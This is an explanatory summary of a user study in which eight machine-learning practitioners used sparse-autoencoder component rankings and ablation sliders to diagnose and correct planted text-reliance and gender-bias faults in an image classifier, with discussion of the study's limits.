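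Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for finding faults in an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder split the model's internal values into components with labels such as "woman," and the tool ranked the components by their contribution to the output. Participants first worked with this ranking alone, then received a slider for each component that could switch it off, leave it unchanged or double its activation.

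The classifier had two known faults, with two planted cases of each. It gave more weight to words written on an image than to the image itself, and it assigned women lower-status jobs than men, for example by labeling a female doctor as a nurse. Seven of the eight participants identified the problem with the words, and all eight identified the gender bias. All eight used the sliders to correct both faults.

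Some participants corrected an output without working out what was wrong or which component was responsible. They could try sliders until the label changed, so a successful repair is weak evidence of understanding. However, six of the eight said they based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes, not only on whether an explanation sounded plausible. The slider let them test an explanation's faithfulness, which most users of XAI tools have never been able to do.

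Everyone used the ranking before the sliders, so practice may account for part of the improvement, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also worried that fixing one image could damage the results for others. Switching off the "woman" component might correct a doctor's job title but cause new errors in pictures where the person's sex matters.

All the participants worked in machine learning. An engineer could use such a tool to find out why a recruitment system had mistaken a doctor for a nurse. The doctor would first have to learn about the mistake, and then find someone with the authority to correct it.
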